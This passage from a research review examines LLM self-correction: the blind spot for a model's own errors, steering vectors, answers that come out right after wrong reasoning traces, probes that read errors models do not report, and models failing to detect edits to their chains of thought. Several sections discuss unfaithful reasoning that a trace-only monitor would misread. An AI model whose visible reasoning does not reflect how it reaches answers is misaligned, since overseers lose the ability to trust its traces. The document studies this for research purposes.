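Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The average is (5, 2) for errors in the model's reply and (3, 2) for errors in the user's message, so the difference d is (2, 0). Subtracting d once (s = 1) turns (5, 2) into (3, 2), the average for a user's error. A larger s moves the activation further in the same direction.

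After trying different settings, Tsui made this change at layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always using the vector from GSM8K-SC. The two controls were a random vector of the same length and the role vector with its sign reversed. If any disturbance were enough to make the model reconsider, these should have worked too. The table shows the percentage of its own errors that each model corrected.

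| Model and set | No steering | Role vector, s = 3 | Random, s = 3 | Reversed, s = 3 | Role vector, s = 5 | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 60.8 | 89.5 |
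| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 26.6 | 57.6 |

At s = 3, the role vector did clearly better than the random vector in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, where the gap was already small and the reversed vector did just as well. For Llama on SCLI5, the random vector eliminated even the few corrections the model made without steering, so the gain over no steering (35 points) is a fairer measure than the gain over the random vector (almost 49 points).

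Steering can also be too strong. When the steering strength s rose from 3 to 5, Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. At s = 5, it occasionally wrote the marker that opens a model's reply before correcting the error, as if its own earlier text had been a user's message. Qwen's controls also became unreliable. On SCLI5, the reversed vector reached 72.4% accuracy, higher than the role vector.

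These results show that the role vector affects self-correction, but it probably isn't the only cause of the blind spot. Subtracting it once removes the average difference between the placements at that point, but changed accuracy by less than 7 points in every case. Even at the best strength, accuracy stayed below the level for a user's errors. One reason may be that the subtraction changes only one token at one layer, while the rest of the text still marks the error as part of the model's reply.

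The stray marker suggests that the vector could represent the start of a new reply, text written by someone else, or both, since moving the error to the user's message changes both. Tsui acknowledges this limit and does not claim that the model recognises its own writing.

### One added word

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3%, with no training and no access to the activations. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. The table gives average accuracy (%) when the error is in the model's own reply, except in the last column.

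| Set | Nothing added | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Qwen3-32B with thinking off averaged 79.3% across the three sets, not far below its accuracy with thinking on. Phi-4 averaged 70.1%, almost the same as its reasoning version.

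The SCLI5 result is fairly weak evidence that the model could already correct its errors. In 142 of the 286 questions, the model only has to say which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so switching to the other option always gives the right answer. The planted text is also wrong in every example, so these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The gains on the other two sets are better evidence of this ability because the model has to work out a new answer.

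Tsui then checked whether "Wait" works by the same mechanism as steering. If so, adding the word should move the activations along the role vector. At layer 13, it moved them towards the user's side by only 0.09 times the vector in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen. Since subtracting the full vector did very little, these small shifts can't explain the word's large effect. Tsui concludes that there are at least two nearly independent mechanisms for correction, and suggests that the second comes from pre-training, in which words like "Wait" often precede a change of mind. The measurement covers only one layer, so the mechanisms could still converge later in the network.

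A model doesn't always need a marker such as "Wait" to correct itself, either. QwQ-32B began 72.5% of its continuations on GSM8K-SC with "Wait". Qwen3-32B with thinking on most often began with "The", and it also corrected most of its errors.

### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu proposed in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026) that a model misses its own error when the error's effects grow as the model writes. They assume that the model's internal state after each token equals the previous state plus an update, that each step can magnify a small change only by a limited amount, and that one direction of change dominates in the long run.

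For each step t, a matrix J(t) describes how a small change in the previous state alters the next one. Multiplying the matrices for T steps gives the effect of an early change on the final state:

F = J(T) × ... × J(2) × J(1)

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is 0.8, applying F repeatedly shrinks a disturbance to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51 of its original size. If ρ is 1.3, the disturbance grows to 1.3, then 1.69, then 2.2 times its original size. The main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. A second theorem is that a marker such as "Wait" will trigger correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

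The theory predicts that training on error-free answers pushes ρ to 1 or above and that reinforcement learning brings it below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu tested four language models, along with image and video generators. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B (with a blind spot of 64.2%), 1.22 for Qwen2.5-7B (61.5%), 0.81 for a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 (9.8%), and 0.74 for QwQ-32B (7.4%).

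The paper's results don't agree with each other, so they support this explanation less strongly than they seem to. The four blind spots average about 36%, but the average for the same four models is 64.5% in the main results, before any intervention. Tsui found exactly the same figure for 14 other models. The paper also treats the distilled model as an example of reinforcement learning, although distilled models learn from written traces.

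The theorem about markers has a more basic problem. The derivation in its proof requires the disturbance to be *smaller* than the threshold, but the stated conclusion requires it to be larger. The threshold is also negative when ρ is above 1, which is the range that matters, so any marker would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range, and they check the effect of "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where, by their main theorem, there is no blind spot to remove.

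The main theorem doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. Its proof treats a user's error as tokens in the prompt and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In *Self-Correction Bench*, both errors are the same tokens with different markers around them. The first assumption is also doubtful, because the running sum in a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) passes from layer to layer within one token, not from one token to the next. Errors may well grow as a model writes, but this account doesn't show that their growth causes the blind spot.

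### Consistency, stopping and being asked

Three simpler explanations don't assume that the model treats its own words specially. First, a language model learns to continue text, and text that contains "3 + 4 = 6" usually goes on to use the 6. Second, models tend to end their turn after a complete reply such as "The answer is 3.", though this matters less on GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC. Third, nobody has asked the model to check its work, whereas a user who sends a wrong answer seems to want a response to it.

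In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the third explanation directly. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as one of the model's own thoughts. For each setting, they kept 30 problems where the model carried on without pointing out the error. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning and correct anything that looked wrong. In the others, they made the same request and added an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a block labelled as memory. A language model judged whether each continuation explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

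The table gives that percentage for the maths problems. The last two models are reasoning models.

| Model | In its own thought only | Copy in a user's message | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

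At least one kind of copy made a significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and problem type, with best gains of 23 to 93 points. The gain for gpt-oss-20B was not significant. In a small check, R1 identified the error every time, wherever it appeared.

Neither a missing request nor stopping can explain this gap, because every condition included a request that made the model write something new. Stronger warnings didn't help much. Qwen2.5-72B identified the claim in 3.3% of cases when told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, and in 0% when told the same about its arithmetic. Asking it to restate and verify each result raised the rate only to 23.3%.

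A copy might also help by drawing attention to the claim, but a second copy inside the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. Putting the copy in brackets or behind a neutral label, without changing its role, raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%, compared with 70.0% for the memory block. So part of the effect comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and a larger part from presenting it as coming from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of "addressability", meaning that the model can check the claim but doesn't treat a piece of its own thinking as something it can single out and reject. They looked for a sign of this by probing the final layer's activations, but the probe could not predict which errors the model would identify.

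Chen and colleagues counted how often models explicitly rejected the error, whereas Tsui counted correct final answers. When Chen's team scored final answers instead, the placement of the error made no significant difference, because models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the wrong one. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss in *Self-Correction Bench* comes from continuing an unfinished reply without being asked to check it, and that the role of the text mainly affects what the model says about the error. With only 30 problems per setting, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

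Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. On maths problems it could solve, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong value from its own thoughts about 83% of the time, but adopted the same value from another source at most 3.3% of the time. In this test the claim appeared in only one place, as in Tsui's experiment, whereas in the main test it always remained in the model's thoughts. Consistency would explain this result well, because a value in the middle of a calculation is much easier to build on than one from outside. The model's caution about outside claims was also easy to remove, since an instruction to treat the memory as true without verifying it raised adoption to 70%.

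Tsui found that "Wait" had a large effect when it was put in the model's own text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the word is incidental, because a user's message that began with it did no better than one without it. The two results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues never put the word in the model's own text.

Further experiments could separate the remaining explanations:

- To test stopping, an experimenter could prevent the model from ending its reply for the first 50 tokens, or add a neutral word such as "So" in place of "Wait". If accuracy rose as much as it does with "Wait", models would mainly need a reason to keep writing.
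- To test consistency, the error could go in an unfinished user's message that the model has to continue as the user. A model that let the error pass there too would be following the text, whoever wrote it.
- To test authorship, Tsui's role vector could come from errors in earlier turns, half of them the user's and half the model's, so that a new reply follows in both cases.

The causal evidence also covers few models. Tsui fine-tuned one model and steered two. All were Llama or Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no reasoning training. The same causes may operate in larger chat models, which show the same gap, but no one has tested this by steering them. Phan and colleagues found a "critique vector" in reasoning models, but they studied how models recover from planted errors, not why the placement of an error matters.

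## When the final answer is right, has the model noticed the error?

When the final answer is right, there is often no good evidence that the model noticed the error. Distilled reasoning models frequently write a trace that stays wrong to the end and then give the right answer. The simplest explanation is that they solve the problem again while writing the answer. Researchers have also found that models' activations contain information about errors, but models rarely report it, and attempts to make them act on it have had mixed results.

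### Recovery that the text explains, and recovery that it doesn't

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for three ordinary chat models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B). They took each model's correct solutions to word problems, changed one number, removed everything after it and had the model finish the solution. They excluded cases where the changed number couldn't affect the answer, so the model could reach the right answer only by recovering from the error.

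Three annotators then read the recoveries. They called a recovery faithful if the text supported the right answer, for example with a statement that there was a mistake, a redone calculation, or the correct value straight after the wrong one. They called it unfaithful if the right number appeared later with no explanation, or after text that made no sense.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 replaced a wrong number with the right one without comment. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's total from $125 to $123. GPT-4 used the $123 to work out that Daisy has $173, but it used $125 for Samantha when it added up all three amounts. Its answer was $398 instead of $400, so it didn't recover.

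The table gives the GSM8K results as percentages of all altered solutions. The researchers added either 1 (a small error) or 101 (a large error) to the number.

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
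| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, but GPT-4 usually explained the correction and the other two hardly ever did. Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce explained and unexplained recoveries, because changes to the error affected the two differently. They also write that whatever increased one kind decreased the other, but in Llama 3 large errors increased both.

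Some of the difference between the models may come from how the software handled messages. The researchers supplied the altered solution as one message from the model and collected the rest of the solution as another. If GPT-4 began a new message while Claude continued the old one, GPT-4 would have had a much more natural opening for a comment such as "I'm sorry, that's not correct." The same problem affects measurements of the self-correction blind spot.

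GPT-4 also recovered less often when the wrong number appeared twice. On GSM8K, it recovered 95.0% of the time when the error was a miscopied number that it could check earlier in the text, 78.6% when it was a wrong calculation, and 26.5% when the solution had already repeated the wrong result. On SVAMP, another of the four collections, faithful recoveries fell from 55.1% after a wrong calculation to 13.6% after a repeated one, while unfaithful recoveries rose from 21.4% to 40.9%. Repeating an error therefore made GPT-4 much less likely to correct it openly, but not always less likely to reach the right answer without doing so.

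### Right answers after wrong traces

Reasoning models make this easier to study because a marker separates the trace from the answer, so researchers can grade the two separately. Phan and colleagues did this on GSM8K, which includes the egg problem, and on MATH500, after planting an arithmetic error at the start of each trace.

Three distilled versions of R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH500 cases. On GSM8K, their traces reached the right result in fewer than 6% of cases.

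Qwen3-4B behaved very differently. Its traces reached the right result in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. Hidden recoveries made up another 20.1% of GSM8K cases. The paper gives two figures for hidden recoveries on MATH500, 10.8% in the text and 5.8% in a table.

Phan and colleagues call a case an explicit correction when the right result appears in the trace, but in some of these cases the model may have replaced the wrong number without mentioning it.

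"Hidden" also has a narrower meaning here than "unfaithful" did in 2024. In the egg problem, the trace ends with the wrong result, but the answer shows how the model got to $18. Yee and colleagues would have counted a full recalculation like this as faithful. But nothing links the trace to the answer, so someone who monitored only the trace would expect the wrong answer.

### Did the model notice, or just solve the problem again?

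Phan and colleagues considered three explanations for hidden recovery. They favour the first, that the model silently detects the error. The model might instead have memorised the answers to well-known problems, or it might ignore the trace and solve the problem again.

The paper's test for memorisation is convincing. GPT-5 rewrote the GSM8K problems with new names, numbers and settings, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. A problem about Janet's ducks, for example, became one about Carlos's orange trees. The distilled models still made hidden recoveries in 68.5% to 71.6% of cases, and Qwen3-4B did so in 48.7%, more than twice its rate on the original problems.

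To test whether models solve the problem again, the researchers kept the planted error and changed what surrounded it. In one version they removed the question, so the model had only the wrong trace to work from. In another they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above,". They also tried closing the thinking section right after the error, so the model wrote no trace of its own. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K cases with a wrong trace and a right answer.

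| Model | Standard test | Thinking closed after the error | Question removed | "Based on my thinking above," |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

Because hidden recovery continued in every version, Phan and colleagues conclude that the models don't simply ignore the trace. But none of these versions stops a model from solving the problem again.

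With the question removed, the trace still contains everything the model needs: 16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for muffins and a price of $2. In the printed example, the model takes these numbers from the trace, adds 3 and 4 to get 7, and goes on to reach $18.

The added phrase also does not force the model to rely on its earlier result. After "Based on my thinking above," the model restated the facts about Janet's ducks and did the sums again. The phrase did reduce hidden recovery, by 8 to 24 points on GSM8K and by more than 20 points for the two larger distilled models on MATH500. This drop is expected if hidden recovery depends on setting the trace aside, since there is no obvious reason why referring to the trace would make recovery rarer if it depended on checking the trace.

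Closing the thinking section early gives the strongest evidence for a second attempt. The model then has to solve almost the whole problem in its answer, and the two larger distilled models did so correctly about 78% and 80% of the time. On MATH500, the rates for the three distilled models were within 0.6 points of those in the standard test, so a complete wrong trace ending in a wrong result made little difference to how often they answered correctly. Qwen3-4B is an exception on GSM8K, where its rate was 80.5% without a full wrong trace and 20.1% with one, so it seems to follow its trace much more closely.

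In the unaltered run of the egg problem, the trace was correct, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still began its answer by saying that it would break the problem down step by step, and then redid all the arithmetic. It used the same opening sentence after the wrong trace. This model seems to normally work through the problem again when writing its answer, whether or not there is anything to correct.

A model might solve the problem again because something in the trace looked wrong, so a second solution doesn't rule out that it noticed the error. To test where the correction comes from, an experimenter could let the model see the question while it writes the trace, then block access to the question and to the numbers 3 and 4 while it writes the answer. If the model still answered $18, the correction must have come from something it had computed while writing the trace.

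Other work also suggests that answers to easy problems may not depend much on the trace. In a pilot experiment for *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026), researchers replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a run without a trace. On small sets of arithmetic, logic and factual questions, the likelihood of the answer often changed only slightly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits what any trace can show about whether a model noticed an error.

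### How rare is hidden recovery without planted errors?

Phan and colleagues also graded unaltered traces. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 1.9% of GSM8K problems, and the rate was below 1% for every other combination of model and problem set. They conclude that this almost never happens without a planted error.

Those percentages are shares of all problems, though, and a model can only recover from a wrong trace if it writes one. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's trace was wrong in 17.5% of the problems: 15.6% where the answer was wrong too and 1.9% where it was right. Its recovery rate after a wrong trace was therefore

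1.9 / (15.6 + 1.9) = 0.11, or about 11%

The table applies the same correction to all four models on GSM8K. The last column gives ranges for the distilled models because the paper reports only that fewer than 6% of their traces reached the right result after a planted error.

| Model | Wrong traces, nothing planted (% of problems) | Right answers after those traces (%) | Right answers after wrong traces, error planted (%) |
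|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | 5 | about 35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.5 | 11 | 55–59 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.3 | 7 | 77–82 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 9 | 74–79 |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the original figures are 74.0% with planted errors and 0.5% without, a ratio of about 150:1. The correction reduces that ratio to about 8:1, and reduces the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio from about 29:1 to about 5:1. Hidden recovery looked so rare in ordinary traces mostly because they are seldom wrong on these problems.

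These rates are rough because the counts are small. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so 0.5% is about seven of them. On MATH500, two of the models made no hidden recoveries from natural errors, and the other two made one or two each.

The remaining gap is still large, but the model solving the problem a second time could explain it. Natural errors come mostly from problems that are hard for the model, where a second attempt is likely to fail too. The gap therefore doesn't show that planted errors trigger a special ability to detect mistakes.

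### The critique vector

The other evidence for silent detection comes from the models' activations. For 1,000 GSM8K training problems, Phan and colleagues compared two runs that both ended in the right answer. One followed a correct trace and the other a trace with a planted error that the model never fixed. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer and subtracted:

v = average of (activations in an answer after a wrong trace − activations in an answer after a correct trace)

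They call v the critique vector. Tsui's role vector, by contrast, compares one error in two speakers' turns.

To see what v might represent, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's last activation into scores for possible next words. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the highest-scoring words included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". For Qwen3-4B, they included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", along with some with no obvious connection to mistakes.

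One would expect words like these in an answer that contradicts the text before it. The vector comes from activations recorded while the model was already writing the right answer, and in one group of runs that answer conflicts with the trace. The vector may therefore represent this conflict, whether or not the model detected an error earlier.

Phan and colleagues tried to rule out a related possibility, that the activations merely reflect the unusual style of a trace with a planted error. They trained a probe to distinguish recoveries from answers after correct traces, which it did almost perfectly, and then applied it to runs where both the trace and the answer were wrong. In the standard test, it classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with about 99% or more of the real recoveries. The researchers consider the lower figure close to the 50% expected from random guessing.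 But the probe would classify hardly any answers after correct traces as recoveries, so 64% to 68% is high by comparison and suggests that the probe responds partly to the faulty trace.

A second probe, which they trained to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, avoids this difficulty because every trace contains a planted error. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovered run above a randomly chosen unrecovered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The probe reached 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500. But it also read the tokens of the answer, and by then the model was writing right answers in the recovered runs and wrong ones in the others. A probe that read the last token of the trace, before the answer began, would be a better test of whether the model had noticed the error.

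### Steering with the critique vector

Adding the vector v to a model's activations makes the model recover more often, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The researchers chose one layer for each model and added α × v there at every step, where α is the strength. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K training problems, apparently with errors planted.

| Model | Vector subtracted (α = −1) | No steering | Vector added (α = 1) |
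|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0 | 42.4 | 63.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.4 | 57.0 | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.7 | 79.4 | 86.3 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose each layer by looking for the largest gap between adding and subtracting the vector on these same problems. The effect also appeared on test problems with planted errors, where Qwen3-4B scored 77% without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and slightly above 50% with it subtracted.

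In the printed examples, steering changes what the model writes in its trace. One problem is about a girl who saves $5 a week for 8 weeks. Without steering, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted 5 × 8 = 30 and confirmed its wrong answer. With the vector added, it wrote that 5 × 8 is 40 and corrected the answer to $60. In the lemonade problem, the same model caught the error $3 + $2 = $6 without steering, but subtracting the vector made it keep the error.

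Steering also helped models find errors in other people's solutions. One solution assumes that Gerald, who earns $30 a day and works for an entire week, works five days. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B marked this as correct without steering, but with the vector added it identified the error, noting that a week has seven days. Adding the vector raised overall accuracy at locating errors by 1.8 to 2.5 points on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, and by 1.3 to 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy for every model on both sets.

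A vector that only made models more suspicious would lead them to reject correct solutions too. The steered models did so slightly more often in some cases, but overall accuracy still rose. As a control, the researchers steered with the model's representation of the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. In one case, though, subtracting the control vector raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on BIG-Bench Mistake by 3.7 points, more than the 2.3 points gained by adding the critique vector.

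A vector the researchers made from MATH problems had much stronger effects on the two larger models. On the harder parts of ProcessBench, subtracting it lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy at finding errors by 20 points, while adding it at the best strength raised accuracy by only 5.

The steering results are good evidence that the vector influences whether a model re-examines its work. They don't show that it causes hidden recovery, since the researchers steered during the trace as well as the answer and reported only whether the final answer was right. Subtracting the vector only while the model writes its answer would be more informative. If the model then repeated the $20 from its trace, that would indicate that the vector causes hidden recovery, as Phan and colleagues claim.

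### Errors that a probe can read but the model doesn't report

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar signal in natural errors. They had nine models solve MATH-500 problems step by step, then trained a probe to predict whether each answer was wrong from the activation at the last token of the solution.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems, meaning it would give a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one about 95% of the time. When prompted to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same model averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. These ratings alone had an AUROC of only 0.67.

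In one example, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly found 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93.

Qwen2.5-3B is an ordinary chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the only reasoning model in the study, and the probe reached 0.85 for it on the new problems. Results for the other models varied. In cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest), the probe scored 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B but only 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B.

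Yuan and colleagues describe this as awareness of errors that the model conceals. A simpler possibility is that the probe measures how difficult a problem is. Models make more mistakes on difficult problems, so a measure of difficulty would predict wrong answers without containing any information about a particular mistake. The probe already reached 0.79 after the first step, often before there could have been an error to detect, which fits this explanation well.

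The researchers checked whether the probe was only measuring problem difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28, so the probe's score reflects something besides difficulty. Two other models showed similar gaps, but Qwen2.5-14B showed almost none. For the reasoning model, right solutions scored slightly higher than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant. The test was weak because only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions, but it leaves no good evidence that the signal in the reasoning model is about errors.

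They then tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers, all on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Steering** away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. At the highest strength, the smaller model lost 6.
- **Choosing** the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems.
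- **Revising** every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models.
- **Replacing** activations in a wrong solution with those from a right one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the two equally reduced it to zero.

In an exception to the general failure, subtracting the error direction in the last experiment raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

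The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal, comparing it to a thermometer that can measure a fever but not cure it. Another of their results suggests that the models' poor ability to revise is at least as much of the problem. When they asked for a revision only if the answer really was wrong, accuracy rose by 1 point. Qwen2.5-3B had got 40 of every 100 problems wrong and fixed only about one of those 40, so even a perfect error signal could not have helped much through this kind of revision.

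### Can both results be right?

Phan and colleagues found that steering repaired many errors, while Yuan and colleagues found that it repaired almost none. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in almost every important respect.

The critique vector separates answers that contradict a wrong trace from answers that agree with a correct one, so adding it may push the model towards contradicting earlier text. The other vector separates wrong solutions from right ones. Subtracting it removes whatever the probe uses to identify a wrong solution, but does not prompt the model to check its earlier reasoning.

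The models also had different opportunities to correct themselves. Reasoning models often return to earlier steps, so pushing them towards doubt can lead to a correction. Yuan and colleagues steered ordinary chat models that wrote short numbered solutions and had little training in rechecking them.

The kind of error probably matters most, since planted arithmetic errors are easier to fix than natural ones. The gains from steering were also very small when Phan and colleagues tested reasoning models on problems without planted errors. On MATH500, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. On two years of AIME problems, with 30 problems a year, no model solved more than two extra problems in either year.

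The steering results on unaltered GSM8K problems are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points with steering, but its accuracy without steering was 57.7%, compared with 96.0% in the same paper's analysis of unaltered traces. The steering experiments used a more random setting, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

### Can models tell that someone has edited their trace?

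A model might also notice a planted error indirectly, by realising that the text isn't what it wrote. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models much larger than those in most planted-error experiments: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They used science questions from GPQA Diamond, 200 MMLU-Pro questions on many subjects, and the 30 problems from AIME 2025.

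They edited the traces in six ways: inserting an irrelevant sentence, deleting one step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing everything the model would see, or swapping in another model's trace for the same question. In the detection tests they edited half the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. An earlier informal study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (Cywiński et al., 2025), found much the same for R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MATH-500. According to Napa and colleagues' summary of that study, the models rarely mentioned edits, but were more likely to mention them when they contradicted the models' instructions or affected a decision.

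Napa and colleagues then warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning. Detection improved only modestly, and in many cases the difference from chance was not statistically significant. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the models often failed to notice even when half the trace was missing. Asking them to look for edits while they continued a half-finished trace, instead of after a complete one, generally gave similar or worse results.

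The models were also no better at detecting edits to their own traces than edits to other models' traces. On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers tested the difference statistically, it was not significant for any model. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions told the models when a trace came from another model. Still, if the models could recognise their own way of reasoning, they should have done better on their own traces.

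In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a trace had been edited and what kind of edit it was, then asked where the edit was. On MMLU-Pro, the models found a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. They did far better with an inserted irrelevant sentence, which gpt-oss-120b located in 42.5% of traces and Qwen3-235B in 89.5%. The inserted sentence was always the same one about the Amazon rainforest, so it stood out in questions on unrelated topics, such as the Korean demarcation line.

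When the researchers instead inserted a sentence that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous step, detection fell well below chance. A model that always answered "not modified" would score 50% on an evenly split set, so a much lower score probably has another cause, such as answers in the wrong format. The drop still suggests that the models were reacting to the change of subject and couldn't generally recognize text they hadn't written.

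The successful cases also depended on visible clues. Kimi K2.5 detected a deletion because the trace discussed options A to G and then jumped to I. It identified a paraphrased step because that was the only option without the phrase "This means". Qwen3-235B detected a swapped trace because the letters of the answer options didn't match the question.

An edit may leave a mark on a model's activations even if the model doesn't report it. Von Recum and colleagues' probes could recognise paraphrased traces, though in other models. Similarly, a probe found information about natural errors in Qwen2.5-3B that the model didn't express when asked.

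None of the six edits deliberately introduced a false step, so these results provide little evidence about whether models notice mistakes. A careful paraphrase changes the text but leaves the reasoning correct, and a wrong sum can look exactly like something the model would write, so noticing an edit is different from noticing a mistake. Chen and colleagues asked models to audit their reasoning, and some could often identify a false claim in it, which is possible without knowing who wrote the claim.

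## Do models that repair planted errors also repair the errors they make themselves?

Models repair planted errors far more often than their own, and training them on planted errors does little to reduce the difference. Training on a model's own failures has given better results, but most studies of this approach only measure whether test scores rise, which can happen without the model repairing any errors.

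### Why a model's own errors may be harder to repair

A planted error can look the same as one the model made itself, but the two differ in how likely the model was to write them. If someone plants 6 as the sum of 3 and 4, a reasoning model would hardly ever have written it, because it gives almost all of its probability to 7. The model's own errors usually come at steps where it had a real chance of going wrong, so if it checks such a step by working it out again, it may well make the same mistake.

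A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's work has 100 steps. It goes wrong 1% of the time on each of 90 easy steps and 50% of the time on each of 10 hard ones. An experimenter who plants an error at a random step will usually hit an easy one, so a second attempt at that step fails with probability

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.06

The model's own errors fall mostly on the hard steps. It makes 5.9 errors on average, 5 of them on hard steps and 0.9 on easy ones, so a second attempt fails with probability

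(0.9 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.5) / 5.9 = 0.43

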